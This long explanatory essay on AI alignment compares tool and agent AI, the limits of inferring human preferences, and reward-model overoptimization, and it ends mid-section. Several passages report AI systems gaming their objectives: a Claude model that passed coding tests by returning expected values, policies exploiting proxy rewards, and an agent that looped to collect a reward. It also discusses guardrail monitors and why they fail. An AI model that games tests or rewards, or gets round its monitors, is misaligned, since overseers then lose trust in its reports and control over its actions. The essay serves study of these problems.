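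Most of these choices happen inside a computer, so they are limited evidence about tools. AlphaGo's practice games, for example, affected nothing outside the computer. A survey program that selects its next question no longer separates learning from choosing, but it can still leave every decision about the riverfront to the planner. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would lose only what it could learn by acting in the world, for example by staging a trial concert and counting the complaints.

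Gwern denies that there is a sharp line between a program and its surroundings, and argues this using Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic, and their phones send the results back to Google. Gwern also assumes that Google constantly tests different versions of the app to get people to use it more, and suggests that Google Maps may be an agent with a hidden goal. That description fits the whole business, including the staff who decide which version to keep, better than it fits the calculation that ranks the routes.

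His YouTube example is harder to answer. Engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the new system could lead users "toward a different state". By its own measure, the company got better results from a system that acted on its audience than from a predictor, which supports both the technical claim and the social one.

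Recent evidence on whether agents learn better is indirect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Models are therefore getting better at the kind of choice Gwern thinks will make agents superior. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic believed AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

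Neither result compares an agent with a tool trained using the same computing power. Such a comparison would need one model that chooses its own data and experiments and another that learns from a fixed dataset. Gwern's prediction of a growing gap in intelligence has not been tested in this way.

A tool can also become an agent less directly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on AI risk, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, because long tasks require initiative. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, though nobody had asked it to. If the argument is right, a developer who trains only for results may get some agency without choosing it, and deleting the loop would not remove it. The example is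 weaker evidence for a general rule, since the model was already working as a coding agent when it cheated.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that stays within the available money, energy and social influence. Because the AI is itself one of the most effective resources available, he argues, the best plan the tool could recommend for almost any goal would be to turn it into an agent with that goal.

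The planner's program can produce such a plan without wanting anything. Suppose it gives the finished concert stage 71 points and subtracts 1 point for every 50 hours of staff time. A plan that needs 500 hours of staff time scores 61. A plan that gives the program control of the contracts and schedules needs only 50 hours and scores 70, so the program recommends it.

If the planner's utility function gave 15 points for keeping those decisions with county staff, the first plan would score 76 and the ranking would change. But a consultation with residents about riverfronts would probably not cover who should run the project. The planner can still reject the recommendation, but only if she notices what it involves. Armstrong points out that the plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice.

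In the comments on the post, a critic objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan can contain. Another critic expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong said he could construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

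The spread of coding agents does not show whether advisory models tend to recommend giving AIs more authority. Developers built these agents because customers wanted work done, and did not need a model to recommend it. A better test would be to give advisory models ordinary planning problems and count how often they recommend giving an AI more authority than the job requires.

### What the replies concede

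Eric Drexler replied in 2019 that society can get the benefits of general intelligence from many specialised services. Each would do a limited task, and some would develop new services. One might design the riverfront, another estimate the cost and another check the drainage, and no system would pursue the town's goals as a whole. Drexler accepts that agency has advantages but expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically.

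In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom had already objected that a modern economy has too many tasks for special-purpose software, and that some of them would change before the software was ready. Services that build services are an answer to this objection, but they also automate the software development that Bostrom considered most dangerous. So far, general-purpose models do much of the work, which counts against Drexler, but firms often give them bounded jobs that end in a pull request, which is close to how he expected services to work.

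The computer scientist Boaz Barak largely accepts Gwern's claim about demand but disputes the one about intelligence. He expects agents to be useful and does not insist on keeping people in the loop. But he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict fixed data. He wrote that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, went into the predictor, and that a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot.

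If he is right, a system can become very capable without acting, so separation sacrifices less capability than Gwern believes. The same ratio also makes separation easier to undo. If a predictor cost $100 million to train, an adapter would cost about $100,000, and anyone with a copy of the predictor could add one. But the ratio describes a model from 2022. Developers have since put much more computation into training models by trial and error, so the agent layer may no longer be small.

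The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, want the law to favour tools. Aguirre would impose the strictest liability on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and more lenient rules on systems that lack one of the three. Suppose an agent would save a firm $1 million a year more than a tool would, but carried a 1% annual chance of causing $200 million of damage. The firm would choose the agent if it weren't liable for the damage, but liability would add an expected cost of $2 million a year and make the tool the better choice.

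This proposal accepts that an unregulated market will often favor agents, and tries to make them more expensive. It would have little effect on a firm that could go bankrupt before paying, or on one in a country without the rule. Tallinn's loop also makes the law harder to write, because the same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another. A rule that covered only the model would miss the surrounding program that makes it an agent.

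LawZero's proposal to use its predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents is the largest concession to this argument. The agents would do the work, and the guardrail would check each proposed action for risk of harm, as it checks the predictor's own answers. Because a machine would do the checking, the owner would avoid much of the delay of waiting for people. The predictor would also be separate from the agent it checked, unlike the agents that review their own code.

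If Gwern is right that agents become more intelligent than predictors, the guardrail may fail to recognise a harmful action the agent finds. The guardrail also works only if the agent's owner cannot or will not switch it off, and the owner gains most from doing so.

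## How faithfully what people want can be written down

Even if a system's owner keeps it from acting, whatever competitors do, the record of what people want still has to be good enough for someone else to use. A planner who never met the residents has to work from what somebody stored about them, and a guardrail has to check an agent's plans against somebody's definition of harm. Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, even if the observer sees all of it. This limits the easiest way to make a record, which is to watch what people do instead of asking them to fill in a questionnaire.

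### Three explanations of the same walk

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this even for an observer who already knows the person's policy, π, which gives what she would do in every situation. The observer has to split π into a reward function, R, which scores each action in each situation, and a decision rule, p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

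Suppose a resident walks by the river on dry Saturdays and goes to the library on wet ones. Let the score R be 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. R explains her behaviour perfectly if she always picks the action with the highest score. But −R, which is −1 for what she does and 0 for the alternatives, explains it equally well if she always picks the action with the lowest score. She would also behave this way if she wanted nothing and followed a fixed habit.

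| Explanation for a dry Saturday | Score for walking | Score for the library | How she chooses | Effect of closing the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Highest score | She loses what she wants |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Lowest score | She is spared what she dislikes |
| Habit, with no wants | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores | She does not mind |

Observing her further cannot help, because the three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation she could be in. Other explanations fit too, since any reward function can be paired with a decision rule that produces her behaviour. A machine that acts on a guess therefore takes a large risk. If the worst possible mistake would lose 100 points of reward, then for any plan the machine follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the plan lose at least 50.

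Armstrong and Mindermann also show, more surprisingly, that we can't rule out the absurd-sounding anti-rational resident by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually would. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying p to R gives back the whole policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each explanation in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so if the policy takes a million bits, all three take slightly more than a million.

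A realistic account of the resident would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. With thousands of such details, the account might be 1.2 million bits long, and a rule that favours simplicity would reject it.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, noting that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Their result about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture. Whatever the right account is, reversing both its reward function and its decision rule adds only a few lines, so descriptions of what a person wants and of the exact opposite are always about equally simple.

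### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They call them normative assumptions.

The usual assumption in machine learning is that people choose well, with some random error. The probability of a choice is then proportional to exp(βU), where U is its utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a resident values walking at 1 and the library at 0, and β is 1, she walks 73% of the time. An anti-rational resident, who tends to pick the option she likes less, would also walk 73% of the time if her utilities were −1 and 0 and β were −1. Requiring β to be positive rules out this second explanation, but it also makes the model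 treat consistent mistakes as wants. If a resident always buys chocolate at the checkout and later regrets it, the model still infers that she strongly wants it.

This assumption still leaves many reward functions that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial one, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For a resident who walks 80% of the time and goes to the library the other 20%, the rewards are −0.22 for walking and −1.61 for the library. They reproduce her behaviour exactly because they only restate it. Reward functions that fit equally well can lead to different predictions about what she will do once the council builds a bridge. Experiments can help here, unlike in the case of the anti-rational resident, because researchers can change people's surroundings and see how they respond. Some predictions are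 also the same whichever of the reward functions is correct.

A person who is still learning reveals even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices become nearly as good as the best fixed strategy over time. In general, her behaviour reveals only her favourite action in each situation, so a planner who could not provide it would not know her second choice. The paper obtains guarantees about her full reward function if she follows the exp(βU) rule, but that rule assumes she already knows the value of every option.

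Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different tie-breaker, resource rationality, which assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, the resident buys chocolate because she is tired and the queue is moving, so her choices after long thought count for more than her choices at the checkout. This seems the most promising of the general assumptions, because it explains many biases with one principle instead of a list. It also fits an anti-rational person badly, since she would put effort into working out what is best in order to avoid it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it may solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought it would be extremely difficult to apply.

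It can also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand but produce the same move. Reading the procedure in her head would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided one knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

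The most natural solution is to ask Alice, but in the formal setting her answer is another action, and an anti-rational Alice would give whichever answer served her worst. Believing her is also a normative assumption, though few people would object to it. All records made by asking people depend on this assumption, but they differ in how much of the answer they keep.

### Comparisons

Pairwise comparisons, which developers usually turn into Bradley–Terry scores, record the least about what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors compare answers. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the verdicts depended on who was asked. A reward model predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors outside its training data, nearly as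 well as another person would have, but it gave each answer a single score that did not vary with who was judging.

Developers must also choose how to combine people's verdicts, though few do so deliberately. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, pooling comparisons from many people amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 residents rank a park first, flats second and a concert stage third, while 40 rank flats first, the stage second and the park third. The park gets 120 points, the flats 140 and the stage 40, so the flats win although 60% of residents rank the park first. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the flats last, but a planner who saw only the scores would not know it was a compromise.

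The standard model also assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates the problem with reviewers of academic papers. A reviewer who has just read two similar papers is less interested in a third, an average paper looks worse beside an exceptional one, and overworked reviewers are less tolerant. The model ignores these influences, and the textbook warns that the people it misrepresents overlap with already disadvantaged groups, such as junior reviewers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explores varying β with the responses being compared, so that the model does not assume people are equally reliable every time, though somebody still has to decide which judgments are biased.

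Comparisons lose the reason for a preference more completely than anything else. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which a user tells a chatbot about having "a flurk in my glooben". Both candidate replies politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, and wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, the choice would naturally be read as a liking for detail, and a reward model trained on it might learn to favour length.

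A vote also doesn't record how important the voter's reason is. One resident may oppose riverfront flats because she thinks it wrong to house families on a flood plain, while another dislikes the colour of the drawing, but each adds one vote for the park. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticises the training of language models on feedback for treating a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike.

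### Written principles

A written set of principles can include reasons, and people who did not build the system can read it and object. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose such principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the public's principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

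These tests measured the behaviour of the trained model, not how well the principles matched what the participants wanted, which matters more to someone who only means to read the principles. The researchers also had to merge similar statements and reword them before training, so the final text was partly theirs.

Inverse constitutional methods start from people's past comparisons. A language model suggests principles that might explain each choice, such as "prefer the more detailed answer", and software keeps those that best predict the choices in the whole dataset. The resulting list is much shorter and easier to inspect than a reward model. But different principles can fit the same choices, which is also a problem when inferring what people want from what they do. If longer replies also tend to be more considerate, a rule about length and a rule about tone may predict the choices equally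 well.

Bell and colleagues therefore derive what they call contextual principles from the reasons that annotators wrote beside their choices. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, and software groups similar principles, summarizes the five most central in each group, and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. These summaries leave out some preferences, because people comment only on what they see. For example, annotators rarely ask a model to avoid vile language if it already does so. Bell and colleagues fill this gap with general principles from a separate survey, in which people wrote, before using the models, what they thought any AI should do. The software groups these answers so that minority views remain represented.

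The people they surveyed strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one made by the inverse method, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. They also found it more coherent and morally grounded. When Bell and colleagues trained models on the two constitutions, the models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the new one put more emphasis on ethics and safety. The survey shows that people liked the document, but a popular principle can still be too vague to settle the choice between a park and flats.

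Rewriting can also drop part of what someone asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a participant asks for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The language model turns this into three principles, none of which is about respect. Another participant's answer may well have added respect to the final list, but the person who asked for it would have to read the list to find out.

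AI companies now publish documents of this kind for their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized its document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that the model should serve what people value, within limits set by the company, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment for cases their instructions don't cover.

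The Model Spec is stored apart from the model, and anyone can read it without running the model. But OpenAI trains its models to act on it, so it doesn't separate learning what people want from choosing what to do, or choosing from carrying out the choice. It mainly records what OpenAI thinks its models should serve, and the model has to work out during the conversation what a particular user wants. Replacing detailed rules with judgment may improve behaviour in cases nobody foresaw, but a reader can predict less of that behaviour from the document. More of the record of preferences the model uses is then inside the model, where it is harder to inspect.

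In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more generally to recording what people want as plain text. They argue that text can contain a slogan as easily as a value, and that it need not explain how one principle supports another. They give the example of AI moderators that follow a rule against slurs and ban members of minorities who are reclaiming those words. Developers then have to patch the rule each time it fails.

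### Values linked in a graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to add the missing structure. They asked people how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. A language model then interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing well in that situation, and wrote the answer on a "values card". In a consultation about the riverfront, someone who voted for a park and someone who voted for a concert stage might both end up with a card about noticing where teenagers can meet without spending money. Their votes alone would not have revealed this shared value.

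The links come from a second round of questions. Participants read about a person who used to act on one card and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough of them agree, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards that gain the most support this way become the recommended values for that situation.

The researchers tested the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. On the abortion question, the values near the top often came from women with relevant experience, although nobody had given them extra votes.

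These are impressive figures for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction, not how often the graph would predict a participant's choice between two actual proposals. A graph may show that providing somewhere for teenagers to meet is wiser than maximizing visitor numbers without showing a planner how much money to spend on the meeting place. The method also depends on people's judgments about what makes someone wiser. These are normative assumptions too, but the participants make them themselves, and a reader can see where.

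Edelman and colleagues want to extend this approach from chatbots to markets and government. They propose "thick" models of value, which would record why people care about something and how their values support one another. For example, a person may care about her health so she can be there for her children. An assistant that had this information might suggest a walk with her children instead of a diet designed to add two years to her life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built them.

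The proposal's argument against comparisons is useful even to someone who prefers a simpler record. One could ask about endless pairs of options, and choosing among them already requires a theory of what matters. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, one has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind would be revealing. Similarly, the staff who picked which riverfront plans to compare would determine much of what the record could contain.

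### Simulated individuals

A simulated person can answer questions that nobody thought of when making the record. Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

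The participants also took a long social survey, then took it again two weeks later. The simulations matched the participants' original answers about 69% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the researchers divided one figure by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The simulations were wrong about almost a third of the answers. News reports often described them as 85% accurate, but the figure means that they reproduced people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. Simulations that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added a good deal. Results were weaker for games in which people divided or entrusted money.

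Later tests have had less favorable results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues compared people's answers with those of simulations of the same people on 164 measures across 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the simulations put people in the right order and 0 would mean they did no better than chance. The simulations' answers also varied less than the people's. The simulations were more accurate for educated, well-paid and politically moderate people. They were based on long questionnaires instead of interviews, so the study did not test Park's method directly. But it asked about many new subjects, which is how a planner would want to use such a record.

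A planner could ask a thousand simulated residents whether they would accept riverfront flats if rents were capped. Comparisons, principles and value graphs would at best let her infer an answer. But the simulated answers would be fluent even when they were guesses, and a resident's interview transcript might contain nothing about housing. Simulation seems especially attractive for finding out what people who rarely attend meetings want, but its errors would be worst for them if they are also poorer or have less schooling. The interview transcripts might be a better record than the simulations, because she could at least check what a resident had said.

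### Whether preferences are the right thing to record

Most researchers working on these methods assume that they should record preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers use preferences in place of values, which they never define.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake, partly because people work out many of their preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. A list of someone's past preferences does not show how she would handle a new choice unless it includes what she was trying to achieve. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as products of social life. If that is right, a resident may have no settled preference for a consultation to uncover, and the consultation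 itself helps to form one.

Some options also cannot be ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who could stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding ten dollars to one would make her prefer it, and it plainly would not. A utility function must give each option a single number, so it records either a ranking or a tie, and both are wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend sets of numbers or ranges, which can represent the absence of a ranking. They accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

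A third difficulty is that people answer different questions when they state a preference. Users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most of them might also think that nobody should build it. A developer who took the first answer as support for building the chatbot would reach the wrong conclusion, even if the users had reported accurately what they would enjoy.

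Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning each system with norms suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it was unsure what someone wanted, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm others. The norms for a county's planning software might require it to report minority views and never hide the cost of an option. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise allows standards for a role to override preferences in some circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already aligns systems with norms. Annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard.

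This account of how an assistant should behave is persuasive, but it still requires a record of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn the preferences of the person it is helping. Norms would stop the planning software from misusing the residents' answers, but the planner would still need those answers to decide what to build. People may also disagree about the norms, and settling that requires another consultation.

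The philosopher Cameron Pattison offers the best defense of relying on preferences. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) compares training on human feedback with non-ideal theory, the view that one can reduce injustice without first describing a perfectly just society. Likewise, annotators can recognize that one answer is less hateful than another without a complete theory of value. Developers correct the worst faults, collect more comparisons and repeat. In a later article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the features critics call defects, including the lack of fixed principles, are strengths when people disagree and circumstances are complicated.

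He adds that an ideal can mislead. Suppose the ideal riverfront has a tram and no cars. If the county cannot afford the tram, banning cars would bring the riverfront closer to the ideal but might leave older residents unable to get there. And if the ideal is good because it is quiet, cheap and easy to reach, the planner can compare the available plans on those points without describing the ideal.

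Pattison shows that comparisons can be useful before anyone has settled what values are. But his reply does not recover the reasons that comparisons leave out, and repeated correction works only for faults that annotators see. He also expects ideal theory to matter more for long-term planning, which is what a county does when it plans a riverfront. His defence also depends on revision. Developers can release a model, learn what people dislike about it and collect new comparisons within months. If a county stores its residents' comparisons and builds nothing, the residents have no result to complain about, and errors in the record go uncorrected.

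## What happens to a record when a system optimizes for it

Errors in a record can last for years without doing much harm if nobody acts on the record. But a program that searches for the highest-scoring option is likely to find those errors, because overrated options have a better chance of coming first.

Gans gives a numerical example about a language model's answers that applies equally well to riverfront designs. Suppose a program generates three kinds of design. In the record, 60% of each score depends on the design's real quality and 40% on how striking the drawing looks.

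| Kind of design | Share of designs | Real quality | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded park | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Open lawn | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Striking sculpture garden | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

When two designs of different kinds are picked at random, the one with the higher score in the record is better about 92% of the time. But sculpture gardens, the kind with the highest score, are the worst of the three kinds. If a planner builds one design at random, its average quality is 0.74. Building the top scorer out of four raises the average to 0.84, but building the top scorer out of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that the 100 include a sculpture garden, which would then be chosen.

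Overoptimization means pushing a measure so high that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Studying overoptimization directly would mean asking people about an enormous number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them. In this setup, the gold model represents the residents and the proxy represents the record.

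The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and his co-authors measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

using the natural logarithm. Picking the best of 10 gives a divergence of about 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the fitted curve for the gold score is

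R = d(a − b d)

where a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first and b sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. The original model's average is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. All that optimization would then have achieved nothing, and any more would make the answers worse than the original model's.

These round numbers only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. With a worse proxy, where b is 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by trial and error, can move much further from the starting point. Its curve is similar, but with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

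The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to optimization producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not produce this decline. Suppose each recorded score is the true value plus noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. An option that scores 2 points above the mean then has a true value 1 point above it, on average. The planner's chosen option is worse than its score indicates, but higher-scoring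 options are still better on average.

The main limitation is that the gold model is not a person. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the comparisons, but not how far the comparisons depart from what people want. A real consultation would have both problems.

### Current reward models

The pattern has survived a change of models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the earlier one, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

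√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the optimizer may use. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. More data therefore allows more optimization, but only slightly more.

Their theory also shows that if a proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, optimizing harder never lowers the true reward on average, though the gains eventually stop. Such a proxy resembles the honest estimate that LawZero wants from its predictor, but in practice trained reward models often fall short of it.

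Accuracy can fall quickly when a model is trained on a proxy reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between steps 15 and 45 of training a model on legal questions, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on a separate set of questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and more legal jargon.

Written criteria have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained to satisfy a written marking scheme for medical answers reached its best score on a separate medical test, 31.2%, around step 240. Its test score then slipped, while its score on the marking scheme kept rising to 72%. A similar model for science lost 22 points from its peak. So principles that people can read and criticise may still be a poor training target.

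Average quality can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose overall success rate rises during training while one kind of mistake becomes more common, so someone watching only for a fall in the success rate would miss the problem.

Removing the separate record does not solve the problem. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they overoptimize in much the same way.

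To predict whether a reward model will hold up, developers usually show it pairs of answers and count how often it picks the better one. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), this accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n selection but isn't enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning. One reason, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, is that the optimizer may produce answers quite unlike those in the test. Another is that accuracy counts all errors equally, though some matter more than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that optimizing for an imperfect proxy does not always end in a decline, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some wrong rankings are harmless or even help training.

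Even consulting a record can be less reliable than its test accuracy suggests. Leading reward models score 95% or more on a popular test, but in *reWordBench* (2025) many did worse than chance after researchers altered the inputs in ways that should not have changed the ranking. A planner who consulted such a record might get a different result by rewording the same question.

Developers can collect new judgments during training and update the proxy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested this with a stronger model acting as the expert. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, training overoptimized it again within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust, so the reasons behind a preference are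 useful for training as well as for human readers.

### Mistaking the means for the end

Some small errors in a record make the best-scoring behaviour terrible. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a record credits a step towards a goal as if people wanted the step for its own sake. Their example has three states, which could represent a riverfront.

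Suppose residents value an ordinary month at 0, a month of building work at −1 because of the noise, and a month in which something new opens at 100. After an opening, ordinary months return, each with a 1% chance of starting another project. Once work has started, the program that manages the site can finish the project and open it the next month, or it can keep building. The best policy is to start whenever possible and finish at once, which is worth 0.97 a month on average.

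Now suppose the record gives building work a score of 1 instead of −1, because residents who approved of it were thinking about what would open afterwards. By the recorded scores, building forever is worth 1 a month and finishing each project is worth only 0.99, so the program never finishes a project. This error of 2 points, on a scale that runs to 100, leaves residents with −1 every month, the worst average possible.

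The standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this error. It assumes that people judge a short sequence of events by what they enjoy during it, but people often also consider what it will lead to. Marklund and his co-authors prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward. In the riverfront example, the program would then keep building forever if an opening was worth more than about 1.01.

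The error is dangerous only when the real goal cannot happen often and a system can repeat or prolong a step towards that goal, even though the step itself is worth less than average. For example, the player in the video game Montezuma's Revenge has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If its reward model gives credit each time a patient resists for a minute, the therapist may keep asking patients to resist for just one minute and never build up to a cure, after which it would earn nothing more.

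The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general one for future work. Still, the theorem illustrates an advantage of reading a record over optimizing for it. A planner who read that residents approved of building work would assume that they also wanted the work to end.

A developer could correct this error once somebody noticed it, but a very capable system might then find another. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a lower limit on how much information a fixed goal must contain about what people want if such a system is to pursue it safely. The limit is

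information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average chance that the system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, and D compares a safe result with the result of maximizing an arbitrary goal. If a safe result is worth 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary goal gives a result worth about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the record must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so residents would have to give more than twice as many answers as Bowling Green collected. According to the paper, the requirement for a realistic coding agent is likely to be vastly larger.

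The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is too pessimistic. Someone who dislikes noise from a concert stage will probably dislike it from a racetrack. The paper allows for groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but the requirement then stays large only if p is tiny for whole groups too. The result is best read as a warning about giving an extremely capable system a goal that nobody can change. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a record with very little information can be better than having none if the optimization is weak enough. They suggest updating the goal as the system works, but leave open whether that would prevent a catastrophe.

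### When the system can influence the record

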